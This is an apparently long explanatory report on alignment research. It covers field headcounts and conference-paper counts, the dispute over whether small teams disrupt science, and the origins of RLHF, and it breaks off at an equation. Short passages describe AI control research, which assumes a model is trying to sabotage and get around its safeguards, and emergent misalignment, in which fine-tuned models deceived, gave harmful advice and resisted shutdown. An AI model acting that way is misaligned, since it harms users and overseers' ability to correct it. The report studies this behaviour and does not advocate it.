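# Team size, funding and field structure in AI alignment research: what produces major advances

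## Who does alignment research, and what counts as a breakthrough in it?

Alignment research is technical work that aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. It is a separate subject because developers don't write a modern AI system's behaviour by hand. They train a large neural network on examples and scores, and what it learns can differ from what they wanted. Whether a system is aligned is a separate question from whether it is competent or moral. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* gives the examples of an aligned system that is too stupid to do its job and another that faithfully runs a phishing campaign for a scammer.

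AI safety research is the wider field that includes alignment research. It also includes work such as testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and defending models against misuse. The boundary between alignment and the rest of safety research is unclear, and those who count people or papers draw it in different places. Arb Research, a consultancy that reviews the field every year, covers only technical work on preventing future systems from having large unintended bad effects, and excludes misuse, policy and security. Most available figures are for AI safety research as a whole.

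Alignment researchers work in many kinds of organisation. Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models, run their own teams; the main three are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The British government's AI Security Institute evaluates models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. University groups include the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. Small non-profits include Redwood Research, and start-ups include Goodfire, which works on interpretability (explaining a model's behaviour from its internal workings). Training programmes such as MATS, a fellowship that pairs new researchers with mentors, also produce research. A few people work more or less alone, such as Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI.

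### What "size" can mean

Arguments about whether small or large groups do better research often confuse three kinds of size. Team size is the number of people on one project. Researchers usually measure it by counting the authors on a paper, but this is a rough measure because an author list can leave out people who built the tools and include someone who mostly gave comments. Employer size is the number of people on an organization's payroll. Field size is the number of people who work on the subject, wherever they work.

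These numbers can differ widely for the same piece of work. Anthropic trains its model Claude on an 84-page set of moral guidelines known as its constitution. One person was the primary author, according to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a column by Parmy Olson that first ran at Bloomberg in March 2026. Anthropic's staff grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, according to the company's stock market filing, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. That is several times most estimates of the size of the technical safety field, though most of Anthropic's staff do other things. Outside alignment, Olson writes that a core team of roughly a dozen, in a workforce of about 4,000, did most of DeepMind's Nobel-winning work on protein folding.

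A big company can house very small teams, so evidence about author counts does not necessarily apply to decisions about where a funder should send money or where a researcher should take a job. Those decisions depend on field structure, which is how researchers, money and topics are distributed across organisations and approaches. A field of six hundred people in one institute would probably produce rather different research from a field of six hundred people working in pairs.

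### What "breakthrough" can mean

An advance can count as a breakthrough because it opens a line of work, settles a disputed question, or becomes standard practice. Breakthroughs in alignment have mostly been new ideas, striking demonstrations, and methods that came into use, though a single breakthrough need not be all three.

AI control is an example of a new idea that gave researchers a different question to work on before anyone had a finished technique. Most alignment work tries to make a model trustworthy. Control researchers suppose that this has failed and that the model is actively trying to get around its safeguards, and they ask whether people could still get useful work from it while preventing sabotage. Redwood Research had turned this idea into a formal research agenda by 2023, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of the field compiled from 323 dated events.

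Emergent misalignment is a demonstration that training language models further on one narrow antisocial task can make them misbehave broadly. The models deceived, gave harmful advice and resisted shutdown, although nobody had directly trained or rewarded any of that. Arb Research lists this as a new agenda that quickly led to a stream of further work. The original experiment contributed a finding about models, and other people could then try to explain, detect and prevent the behavior.

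Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs, is the standard example of an alignment method that came into practical use. *A genealogy of AI safety* traces the technique to papers from 2016 and 2017, and its rough count of preprints on RLHF rises from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. By 2025, RLHF was no longer a safety topic but an ordinary part of building language models.

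Who gets credit for a breakthrough depends on what the word means. The idea of RLHF dates to 2017 or earlier, but companies training chatbots brought it into general use around 2022. Either could reasonably count as the breakthrough, so the claim that "small teams make the breakthroughs" could be true in one sense and false in the other.

### Counting the people

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), the headcount that people in the field cite most, estimates about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical AI safety, spread over some 70 organisations, and about 500 more in policy, governance and advocacy. One FTE is one person's full-time work, or part-time work that adds up to it. Stephen McAleese found the organisations with Google searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool, then checked each one's team page, LinkedIn presence and publications. McAleese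 calls the number for each organisation "an intuitive guess" from that information.

Fitted curves show FTEs growing by 21% a year and organisations by 24%. McAleese assigns each organisation its 2025 staff number for every year since its founding, so FTEs can grow more slowly than organisations only if newer organisations are smaller than older ones. *A genealogy of AI safety* also suggests that newer organisations are smaller. It lists a record 24 foundings in 2024, many of them specialist organisations of one to five people. However, the two lists share many names, so this is weaker confirmation than it looks.

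McAleese's table lists 66 organisations that were still active in 2025, with 604 FTEs between them. The 38 organisations with 5 or fewer FTEs account for only 21% of the total. The five largest have 181 FTEs, or 30%: the AI Security Institute (50), Anthropic (40), the evaluation non-profit METR (31), and Google DeepMind and Apart Research (30 each). Because the larger organisations employ so many of the researchers, the median researcher works in a group of 15, although the median organisation has only 5 FTEs.

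The numbers below are for the same rows, grouped by kind of place. They are approximate because a few rows fit more than one category.

| Kind of place | Organisations | FTEs | Share of FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large AI companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta) | 4 | 90 | 15% |
| Government bodies | 2 | 51 | 8% |
| University groups | 15 | 130 | 22% |
| Non-profits, start-ups, training programmes and lone researchers | 45 | 333 | 55% |

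The last row's share is probably too large, because the likely omissions are all in the other rows. A researcher at CHAI objected under the post that McAleese had only counted people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. The researcher said this left out many academics who do the work without the label, and that many Chinese groups were also missing, including some that do use it. The same commenter put CHAI at 18 technical FTEs, while the table lists 10. McAleese accepted that the figure is a proxy for the size of the field.

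Readers on LessWrong, a forum where much of the field discusses its work, questioned McAleese's counts for the companies. One put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40, and another was surprised that Anthropic's number was so low. McAleese had counted teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability, and conceded that this could be an underestimate and that it leaves out staff who spend some of their time on safety. Another commenter noticed that the figures for past years were higher in this count than in McAleese's 2022 count, and suggested that if a similar revision follows, the true current number could be 50% to 100% higher, or around 900 to 1,200. That estimate is speculative, because part of the earlier increase came from a change in the model and not from finding more people.

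That change in the model also affects the growth rate. Google DeepMind is listed with 30 safety FTEs in 2010, the year it was founded, which cannot be right. The early counts are therefore too high and the curve too flat, so the 21% annual growth rate is probably too low. McAleese's two headline estimates, 300 technical FTEs in 2022 and 600 in 2025, imply growth of about 26% a year, though the 2025 estimate uses a longer list of organisations.

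The totals also differ slightly, though the difference is trivial next to the other uncertainties. The post's text gives 629 FTEs, including those at organisations that have since closed, which matches the sum of the table's rows. The foot of the table gives 645, a figure left over from McAleese's earlier version, which listed Apart Research twice.

No one seems to have repeated the whole exercise since September 2025, but a newer count covers companies. For the column in Mint, Olson asked the business intelligence firm Glass.ai to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for safety staff. It identified 373 people out of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, including 119 at Anthropic. McAleese counted 85 at the first three companies combined. Growth explains only a little of the difference. Glass.ai used a much broader definition of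 safety staff, which included people working on security or protecting users' mental health, temporary fellows and even people who report bugs for a reward. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low but declined to supply better ones.

Arb Research gives a still higher estimate of more than 500 FTEs "in some sense" for "iterative alignment", the routine work of adjusting a trained model's outputs until it behaves as the company wants. Post-training teams do this work at most AI companies. By this estimate, one activity at a handful of companies would employ nearly as many people as McAleese's entire field. Whether these people count as alignment researchers depends on the definition, because they use RLHF and its descendants to make models follow intentions, but most of them are improving a product. That choice determines whether alignment research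 appears to happen mainly inside large companies or in small organisations elsewhere.

### Counting the papers

Papers are easier to count than people. A public dataset from July 2026 covers all 55,794 papers that the leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, had accepted since 2019. It predates NeurIPS 2026. Its compilers used a language model to sort the papers, based on their titles and abstracts, into four classes: AI safety, reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities. The model also assigned each safety paper a topic and scored how central safety was to it.

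The result was 2,328 safety papers, or 4.2% of the total. Safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 (9 papers) to 8.3% in 2026 (999 papers). Most of the growth came after ChatGPT's release, with 101 safety papers in 2023, 370 in 2024 and 744 in 2025.

In a separate count, *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences in machine learning, language processing and AI ethics, and found that safety papers rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. The July dataset shows a similar rise over those years, from 0.7% to 6.1%. The two counts are not fully independent, since both use models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and a similar set of four classes. Silva and Oduro also checked their classifications with a model from another family. The two models agreed on 98% of papers about whether a paper belonged to safety or ethics at all. They agreed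 much less on whether that concern was central enough for the paper to count, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.46, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The upward trend therefore looks solid, though the exact totals remain uncertain.

Some of the measured growth probably also comes from how papers are classified. Under Silva and Oduro's rules, research on fooling an image classifier counts as reliability, while research on fooling a language model counts as safety. A researcher who has studied adversarial attacks for ten years and switches from image classifiers to language models therefore becomes a safety researcher without any change of purpose. Silva and Oduro stress that the scope of "safety" is a choice, and they object that the dominant choice leaves out harms such as racial discrimination, which almost none of the safety papers mention.

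The table below shows the topics in the two datasets. The columns cover different conferences and years, so the proportions matter more than the raw numbers.

| Topic | ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS, 2019–2026 (2,328 papers) | Silva and Oduro: ten conferences, 2020–2025 (2,182 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training (RLHF and similar methods) | 457 | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness (resistance to hostile inputs) | 298 | 127 |
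| Red-teaming (attacking a model to expose failures) | 286 | 422 |
| Safeguards (filters and other defences around a model) | 199 | 124 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising work that people cannot easily check) | 164 | 113 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 11 |
| Monitoring | 53 | 18 |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 19 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 14 |
| Agent foundations (mathematical work on idealised agents) | 27 | 37 |
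| Policy and governance | 26 | 21 |
| AI control | 9 | 2 |
| Strategy and forecasting | 8 | 6 |
| Model organisms (models given a flaw on purpose, for study) | 5 | 3 |
| Biological risk | 3 | 1 |
| AI welfare | 2 | 1 |

Interpretability ranks first in both datasets. Adversarial robustness and red-teaming nearly swap places, which suggests that how papers are divided between them depends on how the instructions to the model are worded. Silva and Oduro have another 91 papers under a heading that the July dataset lacks, for tests of harm and trustworthiness.

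The small numbers near the bottom may be a poor guide to what the field does. AI control has only 9 of the 2,328 papers, yet it is one of the clearest recent cases of an idea that started a line of work. Organisations that McAleese files under evaluations employ 100 of the 604 technical FTEs, about 17%, but dangerous-capability evaluations make up only 2% of the conference papers, probably because these groups often publish elsewhere. The July dataset excludes workshop papers, preprints, company reports and blog posts, where its compilers say a large part of safety work appears. They present the dataset as a measure of how far safety has entered mainstream AI research, and it is much better for that than for finding breakthroughs.

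### Who produces the papers

The July dataset also draws on a full-text search of the safety papers for known safety organisations, programmes and funders. The search matched names from a prepared list against the first page and the acknowledgements, and a language model checked whether each match was an affiliation, a thank-you or a passing mention. One organisation was then chosen as the presumed leader of each paper.

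Under that rule, MATS comes first with 48 papers, just ahead of Mila, an academic AI institute in Montreal, with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. If every affiliation counts, Google DeepMind comes first with 107, ahead of OpenAI with 74 and Anthropic with 51. Company researchers often co-author or mentor work that someone else leads, and the first rule doesn't credit their companies for it. The rule favours fellowships, which count as the host even when they appear only in the acknowledgements. A paper by a MATS fellow with a Google DeepMind mentor would normally be credited to MATS. The compilers admit that they also applied the rule loosely to non-corporate institutions, and credited Mila with some papers its members had only co-authored or mentored.

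A broader definition of the subject changes which organisations rank highest. *How we define AI safety*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks research output, includes any work on making AI systems do their intended job in real conditions with minimal side effects. *Still a drop in the bucket*, also from the Observatory, lists Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford as the largest producers under that definition, and Carnegie Mellon moves into first place when only highly cited articles count. A fellowship, a company or a university can each rank first under a defensible rule, but none of these rules measures how important the papers were.

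Philanthropic funding looks more concentrated. Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), appears in the acknowledgements of 120 of the safety papers, only 5% of the total. The Long-Term Future Fund appears in 10 and the Future of Life Institute in 8. Acknowledgements miss what companies spend on their own staff, because employees seldom list their salaries as funding.

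Only about 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers whose full text the compilers could retrieve had a confirmed link to a safety organisation or funder on their list, which includes the big AI companies. The share fell from 5 of 9 papers in 2019 to 150 of 954, or 16%, in 2026. The known organisations publish more every year, but researchers outside them account for most of the growth. The compilers estimate that their search missed about 10% of affiliations. Correcting for that would raise the 2026 share only to about 17%, though a longer list of organisations would raise it further.

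The value of the outsiders' papers to alignment is harder to judge. The compilers did not score papers for their bearing on the most serious risks, because they found that language models judge this poorly and that people disagree about it. Some of the 800 or so outside papers from 2026 may be narrow work on language models with a sentence about safety in the abstract, while others may be work the dedicated organisations would have wanted to fund. Either way, a history of the field limited to organisations with "safety" or "alignment" in their mission now leaves out most of the people publishing on it at the main conferences.

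## Do small teams make more breakthroughs in science as a whole?

Alignment research is too new to settle whether small teams do better research, so most of the evidence comes from the rest of science. The best-known study is *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, by Wu, Wang and Evans (2019). They analyzed 65 million papers, patents and software projects and concluded that small teams tend to open new directions while large teams tend to extend existing ones. Other researchers have disputed this for years. In October 2026 two of them reported the opposite result, and Wu and two co-authors replied the same month. Nearly all of the argument is about how to measure disruption.

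### How the disruption index works

Wu, Wang and Evans used a citation measure that Funk and Owen-Smith had introduced in 2017 to study inventions. If a paper replaces the work it built on, later authors should cite it without citing its predecessors. If it extends that work, later authors should cite them together. To score a paper (the "focal" paper), you sort later papers into three groups:

- N_F is the number that cite the focal paper but none of its references.
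- N_B is the number that cite both the focal paper and at least one of its references.
- N_R is the number that cite at least one of the references but not the focal paper.

The disruption index is then

$$DI = \frac{N_F - N_B}{N_F + N_B + N_R}$$

The disruption index runs from −1, when every later paper cites the focal paper together with its references, to 1, when every later paper cites the focal paper but none of its references. Suppose 6 later papers cite the focal paper but not its references, 2 cite both, and 12 cite only the references. The index is then (6 − 2) / 20 = 0.2.

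Now suppose the focal paper had listed a few more references, and that 20 other papers cite those. N_R rises from 12 to 32 and the index falls to 4 / 40 = 0.1, though the paper is no less original. The added references can also lower the index by moving papers from N_F to N_B. If two of the six papers that cited the focal paper but none of its original references also cite one of the added ones, the index drops to 0.

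For most real papers N_R is enormous, because almost every paper cites something much more famous than itself. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement*, calculated that the median paper's most-cited reference has 119 times as many citations as the paper itself, and that the median index is about −0.0001. The most-cited reference also receives about 40% of all the citations to a typical reference list, so they argue that the index mostly measures whether a paper has displaced its most famous predecessor. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on DNA did this and scores 0.96, but only about 1% of papers have more citations than their most-cited reference.

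The index is also fragile, because a single citation can move a paper from 1 to −1, as Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025) showed in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*. This happens when two papers make the same discovery and one cites the other. Later papers cite both, and the index counts them all as still relying on the citing paper's predecessors. All ten of the landmark papers on which the index disagreed most with Kim and colleagues' own measure were cases of this kind.

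### What the 2019 study found

Wu, Wang and Evans measured disruption in about 27 million of the works they collected, mostly journal articles from 1954 to 2014. Average disruption fell with each additional team member. Among solo papers, 8.6% were in the most disruptive 5% of all papers, compared with 1.4% of papers with ten authors. Papers by larger teams tended to be cited more, and ten-author papers were 50% more likely than the average paper to be in the most-cited 5%.

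The pattern held for papers with and without figures (a rough way to separate experiments from theory), so it doesn't seem to be just a result of small teams writing more theory. It also held when the same scientist moved between teams of different sizes, so it doesn't seem to be just a result of different kinds of people joining large teams. *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), an earlier version of the study, reports that about two thirds of the effect occurs within individual scientists' own work. The choice of project could still explain both the team size and the score, because a scientist may well write up a speculative idea alone and save the collaborators for a big experiment.

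The 2017 version also shows that the raw effect is small. For the same scientist, each additional author lowers the index by 0.00018. Going from one author to ten would lower it by about 0.0016, while the average Nobel Prize paper scores 0.10. The differences look much larger in the 2019 paper because it mostly reports percentiles, and most scores are so close to zero that a tiny change moves a paper past many others.

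The patent result depends on whose citations you count. Wu and colleagues checked patents from 2009 and found that disruption fell with team size when they used the applicants' citations, but rose when they used those added by patent examiners. They prefer the applicants' citations because examiners tend to cite competing inventions rather than the ones an inventor built on. That seems reasonable, but it means the finding partly reflects how people choose what to cite.

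Wu and colleagues found that among 477,702 papers acknowledging money from major government funders, those by small teams were no more disruptive than those by large teams. They suggest this might be because reviewers are cautious, or because teams write proposals to please cautious reviewers. Funders may also pick teams that were already doing safer work, and the data don't show which explanation is right.

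### Does the result survive a correction for reference lists?

Reference lists have become much longer. The average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli argued in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023) that this growth pushes the index towards zero. Teams have grown over the same period, so team size and disruption would be correlated even if adding authors had no effect on originality.

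*The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) tests the mechanism by comparing two article formats in the journal PNAS. In 2011 the journal began to offer a longer, online-only format called PNAS Plus. The format did not affect how the journal reviewed a submission, and the two kinds of article had similar numbers of authors and citations. But the longer articles had 57 references on average, and the ordinary ones 41. The longer articles' disruption scores were slightly closer to zero, and in the paper's model, their longer reference lists account for the whole difference.

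Petersen and colleagues then analysed 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015, controlling for references, citations, journal and year. Teams of 25 scored 0.09 standard deviations higher than teams of 2, a difference the researchers call noise. The control for citations is open to objection, since a paper's citations come after it and partly reflect how original it was, but the criticism that the effect is small doesn't depend on that control.

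The analysis counted only the citations from each paper's first five years. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, reproduced the positive slope with the same kind of model. When they lengthened the window, the slope turned negative at ten years and stayed negative at 20 and 25. Most of these comparisons used papers from different years, but a check on 676,831 papers from 2005 showed the same reversal between five and 20 years. They attribute the reversal to small teams' work often taking a decade or more to gain attention. They did not address the complaint that the effect is tiny.

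Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, went further than Petersen and colleagues. Using 47 million publications, they first kept the original index but randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were as long as those of solo papers, then recalculated every score. Disruption had fallen with team size at every citation window from two to thirty years, but after the deletion it rose with team size at every window. The length of the window, which had decided the previous exchange, therefore did not affect the direction of the result.

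This test has a problem, because only the larger teams' papers lost references. A solo author who lists ten references has presumably chosen the ten most relevant. A team's paper cut from thirty references to ten keeps a random ten, and may lose a predecessor that later papers cite alongside it. Those later papers then count as citing the team's paper alone, which raises its score. Huang and Xie acknowledge that deletion raises scores mechanically and changes which predecessors remain, and they present the exercise as a diagnostic rather than a causal estimate. The test is good evidence that the original slope is fragile, but weaker evidence that the true slope runs the other way.

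Larger teams have also not always cited more. According to the paper's supplement, solo papers averaged 24.7 references in the 1980s, while papers with ten or more authors averaged 22.3. By the 2010s, solo papers averaged 35.8 and the large-team papers 43.1. The more important difference is probably that many solo papers have very short reference lists, and the index changes fastest when lists are short.

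Huang and Xie's second test used a new measure, the one-reference disruption index. It scores a paper against each of its references separately, as if that were the only one, and averages the results, so an extra reference adds a comparison to the average and no longer inflates the denominator. On this measure, average disruption rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more, with increases in all four broad areas of science they examined. The standard deviation across individual papers is about 0.15, so the rise is roughly 0.4 standard deviations. That would be far larger than anything Petersen and colleagues found, but a caption in the supplement lists the rise as only 0.019, about an eighth of a standard deviation.

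### The sodium condensate and the case against the new index

In 1995 one group made the first Bose–Einstein condensate, an exotic state of matter, from rubidium atoms. Soon afterwards another group made one from sodium that was more than a hundred times larger. Both results contributed to the 2001 Nobel Prize in Physics. The sodium result was a major advance, but it extended the rubidium result rather than replacing it. *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (Lin, Yang and Wu, 2026) reports that the sodium paper scores −0.55 on the original index and +0.61 on the new one.

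This is because the new index gives every reference equal weight. The sodium paper scores −0.59 against the rubidium paper, which has over 5,000 citations, and +0.96 against an earlier paper on an optical trap, which has about 150. Most reference lists contain a few famous papers and many obscure ones, so the obscure ones dominate the average.

Obscure references produce high scores because few of the papers that cite a heavily cited paper can also cite them. Suppose a paper has 100 citations and one of its references has 20. Even if all 20 papers that cite the reference also cite the focal paper, the other 80 cite the focal paper without it, and the score is (80 − 20) / 100 = 0.6. A reference can only produce a negative score if it has more than half as many citations as the focal paper. A heavily cited paper will therefore tend to score as disruptive on the new index, whatever its relationship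 to the work that mattered most to it. Among 511 Nobel Prize papers, Lin, Yang and Wu found 107 with negative scores on the original index, and all but one of them had positive scores on the new index.

This looks like a serious objection to the new index as a measure of disruption. Huang and Xie define a second version that weights each reference by its citations, which might partly address the objection, but their reported results use the unweighted version.

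Lin, Yang and Wu also tried to defend the original finding. They compared papers with the same number of references (20, 30 or 40) among 9.4 million journal articles. Papers by teams, especially teams of ten or more, were more likely than papers by single authors to score in the bottom 5% of the original index, which contains the most strongly developmental work.

That supports only half of the 2019 claim. Lin, Yang and Wu don't give the matching figures for the top 5%, so large teams could produce more of both strongly developmental and strongly disruptive work. This is plausible because a paper needs many citations relative to its references to score far from zero in either direction, and larger teams' papers get more citations.

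The two sides even disagree about whether longer reference lists lower the original index. Huang and Xie find that it falls steeply up to about 30 references. About 85% of the fall remains when they shuffle the citations at random, which suggests that most of it has nothing to do with originality. Lin, Yang and Wu find no consistent trend. Both studies used OpenAlex, a public database of research, but Lin, Yang and Wu kept only journal articles, which may explain the difference.

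Whether the team-size effect is positive or negative currently depends on how you treat reference lists, and on the original index the effect is very small in raw terms. Basing a funding decision on either side's headline claim would be a mistake.

### What prize-winning papers can tell us

Huang and Xie's main argument for trusting their index is that it identifies famous work better. They tested both indices on six lists of papers that experts had honoured. The figures below give the chance that a randomly chosen honoured paper scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

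| List | Papers tested | Original index | One-reference index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing Award (computer science) | 38 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Nobel Prize | 468 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Lasker Awards (biomedicine) | 99 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Test of Time awards (computer science) | 276 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| *Physical Review* milestones (physics) | 270 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| *Science* Breakthroughs of the Year | 318 | 0.26 | 0.95 |

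These results show that the original index is poor at detecting important work. On the last two lists, it does worse than chance. Kim and colleagues also found that, after accounting for citation counts, a paper's rank on the original index did not significantly predict whether it had won a Nobel Prize. Nobel papers kept their high scores even when Kim and colleagues shuffled the citations but kept each paper's number of citations and references the same, so the scores mostly reflected those numbers.

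But the table doesn't show that the new index detects disruption, because prizes go both to disruptive work and to important work that develops existing ideas. Lin, Yang and Wu made this point by ignoring the sign of the original index, so that −0.5 counted the same as +0.5. On their sample, this raised the index's success at finding Nobel papers from 0.78 to 0.89, which shouldn't have happened if nearly all Nobel papers were disruptive.

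Honoured papers also tend to be heavily cited, and the new index favours heavily cited papers for the reason given above. Huang and Xie checked that the number of references could not explain their results, but the number of citations is a more obvious alternative explanation.

A better test would ask experts to distinguish disruptive papers from developmental ones. Wu and colleagues asked 20 scholars to name papers of each kind in their own fields and received 190 nominations. The original index separated the two groups fairly well (0.83 on the same scale as the table). The sample of scholars was small, and the interviewers had first shown them an example of each kind that fitted the index. Still, scoring those 190 papers with the new index would probably be more informative than adding another list of prizes.

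The two computer science lists are the closest to alignment research, but they are weak evidence about it. Only 38 of the 79 Turing Award papers had the data needed for the test. The Test of Time papers come from twelve conference series in areas such as computer vision, databases and software engineering, but not from NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR.

### Evidence that does not use the index

Teams have come to dominate much of science, and their papers attract more attention. *The increasing dominance of teams in production of knowledge* (Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi, 2007) documented this, and Huang and Xie cite it for the finding that larger teams' papers get more citations and are overrepresented among the most visible papers. Larger teams' papers are also less likely to go uncited. In Huang and Xie's data, 39% of solo papers have no citations, compared with 14.5% of papers with ten or more authors.

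Citation counts are biased in favor of larger teams, because each additional author is another person who may cite the paper. Wu and colleagues found that self-citations rise from 2.9% of all citations for solo papers to about 30% for papers with 50 or more authors. Some of the uncited solo papers may also be editorials or comments, which were not meant to attract citations.

Huang and Xie found that Nobel Prize papers have 6.45 authors on average, compared with 2.22 for other papers from the same fields and decades. A few papers with very long author lists could account for much of that gap. Wu and colleagues found that disruptive papers by small teams were nearly three times as common among Nobel papers as among other papers from the same journals and years. The two findings are compatible, since the second partly reflects the high disruption scores of Nobel papers in general.

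Small teams seem to draw on older and less popular work than large teams do. Wu and colleagues found that 7.2% of solo papers, but only 1.6% of ten-author papers, were in the 5% that cite the oldest work. Small teams' own papers also more often take years to attract attention. Wu and colleagues also used the mix of journals a paper cites to measure how unusual its combination of ideas was. Teams of about ten scored highest, and larger teams then fell below single authors.

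*The characteristics of early-stage research into human genes* reports that, until the early 2000s, papers on newly studied genes had about as many authors as papers on familiar ones. If small teams were especially good at opening new subjects, one might expect the papers on newly studied genes to have had fewer authors.

Headcount may matter less than how a team divides its work. In *Flat teams drive scientific innovation*, Xu, Wu and Evans (2022) used 89,575 papers from four journals that publish statements of what each author did. They counted an author as a leader if the statement mentioned work such as conceiving the study, designing it or writing it up, and calculated the share of leaders on each team, which averaged about 0.4. They trained a model on these papers to estimate the share for 16 million others, and its estimates correlated with the true values at 0.66.

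Teams with a larger share of leaders ("flat" teams) were more likely to combine topics that rarely appear together. Their papers got fewer citations in the first ten years and more after twenty. Their work also scored as less developmental on the disruption index, which the other two results don't use. The patterns held at a given team size, and when the same person moved between flat and hierarchical teams. Xu and colleagues say that the causes remain unclear. A project that needs several people's ideas will naturally have several leaders, so the project's novelty may cause the flatness rather than result from it.

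Distance between team members seems to have a related effect. *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2022) compared teams in a single city with teams spread over several. Its main result, which uses the disruption index, is that the share of papers with a positive score falls from 28% for local teams to 22% for teams more than 600 km apart. With controls for field, period, team size and the individual authors, the gap shrinks to only 0.9 percentage points, with 20.4% for local teams and 19.5% for remote ones.

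The data on who does what, as reported by the authors themselves, are more striking. The same scientist helped to conceive the research in 63% of local projects and 51% of remote ones. Distance mattered most between junior and senior scientists. In local teams, a pair of authors conceived the research together about 34% of the time, whether or not one was far more cited than the other. In remote teams, the figure fell from 33% for equally cited pairs to 23% for the most unequal ones. Similarly, *Disentangling the collaboration premium* summarises earlier studies in which international teams were highly cited but produced less novel research.

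The findings on hierarchy and distance aren't independent of each other or of the main dispute. Both use the same number of contribution statements from the same four journals, and Wu is an author of both. Either finding would be more convincing if another group reproduced it with different data.

### How much of this carries over to alignment?

All of these team-size results are associations. Even the best comparisons, which follow one scientist across several teams, can't show what would happen if a funder split a team of ten into five pairs. They also compare papers, while a funder cares about results per researcher. If a solo paper and a ten-author paper had the same chance of being a breakthrough, ten people might produce many more breakthroughs by working separately, or they might not. That depends on how much of each author's time the joint paper took, which none of these studies measures.

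The 2019 finding is particularly hard to apply to a field that grew out of machine learning. The small-team advantage appeared in about 90% of disciplines, and the only consistent exceptions were engineering and computer science. Wu and colleagues think this is because their database covers only journals, while those fields publish mainly at conferences. If so, the study provides little evidence for or against a small-team advantage in computer science.

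Alignment research is also too young to judge by the index. If Lin, Li and Wu are right that the small-team advantage only becomes visible after ten years, the 2017 papers on RLHF cannot be tested fairly until 2027. Emergent misalignment and most work on AI control could not be tested until the 2030s.

Blog posts and preprints make the problem worse. A citation index counts only the works and links in its database, and much alignment work first appears as a forum post that other posts link to. Suppose a team posts an idea, then publishes it in a paper that cites the post, and later authors cite both. If the database includes the post, the paper looks developmental, because it keeps being cited alongside an earlier work that contains the same idea. If the database leaves the post out, the paper may look highly disruptive. The choice of database could affect the score more than anything the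 team did, so it would be more useful to look at [how many people actually worked on each advance] than to calculate disruption scores for the field.

The evidence on how teams work may transfer to alignment somewhat better than evidence based on citations, since it concerns how people develop ideas together. Many alignment projects pair a junior researcher with a senior mentor, and such pairs conceived fewer ideas together when they worked at a distance. But the underlying papers appeared in *Nature*, *Science*, PNAS and *PLOS ONE*, where a typical project may involve a laboratory, and a senior author may have designed the study before the junior one arrived. Distance might matter less for an alignment project that needs only a few people, a shared document and access to a model, but none of these studies tested that.

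## How many people were behind the best-known advances in alignment?

We can't yet conclude much about alignment from citation measures, but the field is small enough to go through its main advances and count the people behind each one. A fixed rule reduces the risk of picking examples because they fit a theory. We include an advance if at least two independent reviews of the field treat it as the start of a line of work.

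Three reviews cover enough ground to be useful. Arb Research surveyed technical work in 2025, a history compiled from 323 dated events covers 2005 to mid-2026, and *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) follows the field from Alan Turing to the early 2020s. The first two are not fully independent, because they come from the same online community and probably share its blind spots. Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry and admits to capturing mostly "legible work on legible problems". The reviews also tend to name lines of work rather than papers, so identifying the paper that started each line still requires judgment.

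RLHF easily qualifies as a major advance. So do sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a model's internal activity into understandable parts. The 323-event history counts them as part of interpretability, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, credits two 2023 papers with establishing the method for modern language models. The case for emergent misalignment is weaker. Arb Research lists it as a separate agenda, but the finding dates only from 2025, and the best evidence of its importance is how quickly other groups took it up.

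### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximise a score. This works well for games, but many tasks have no obvious score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used people's choices in place of a score. Of the paper's six authors, three listed DeepMind as their employer, two listed OpenAI, and Tom Brown listed only a personal email address.

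In their method, a person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each moment of a clip a score, $\hat{r}$. The predicted chance that the person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

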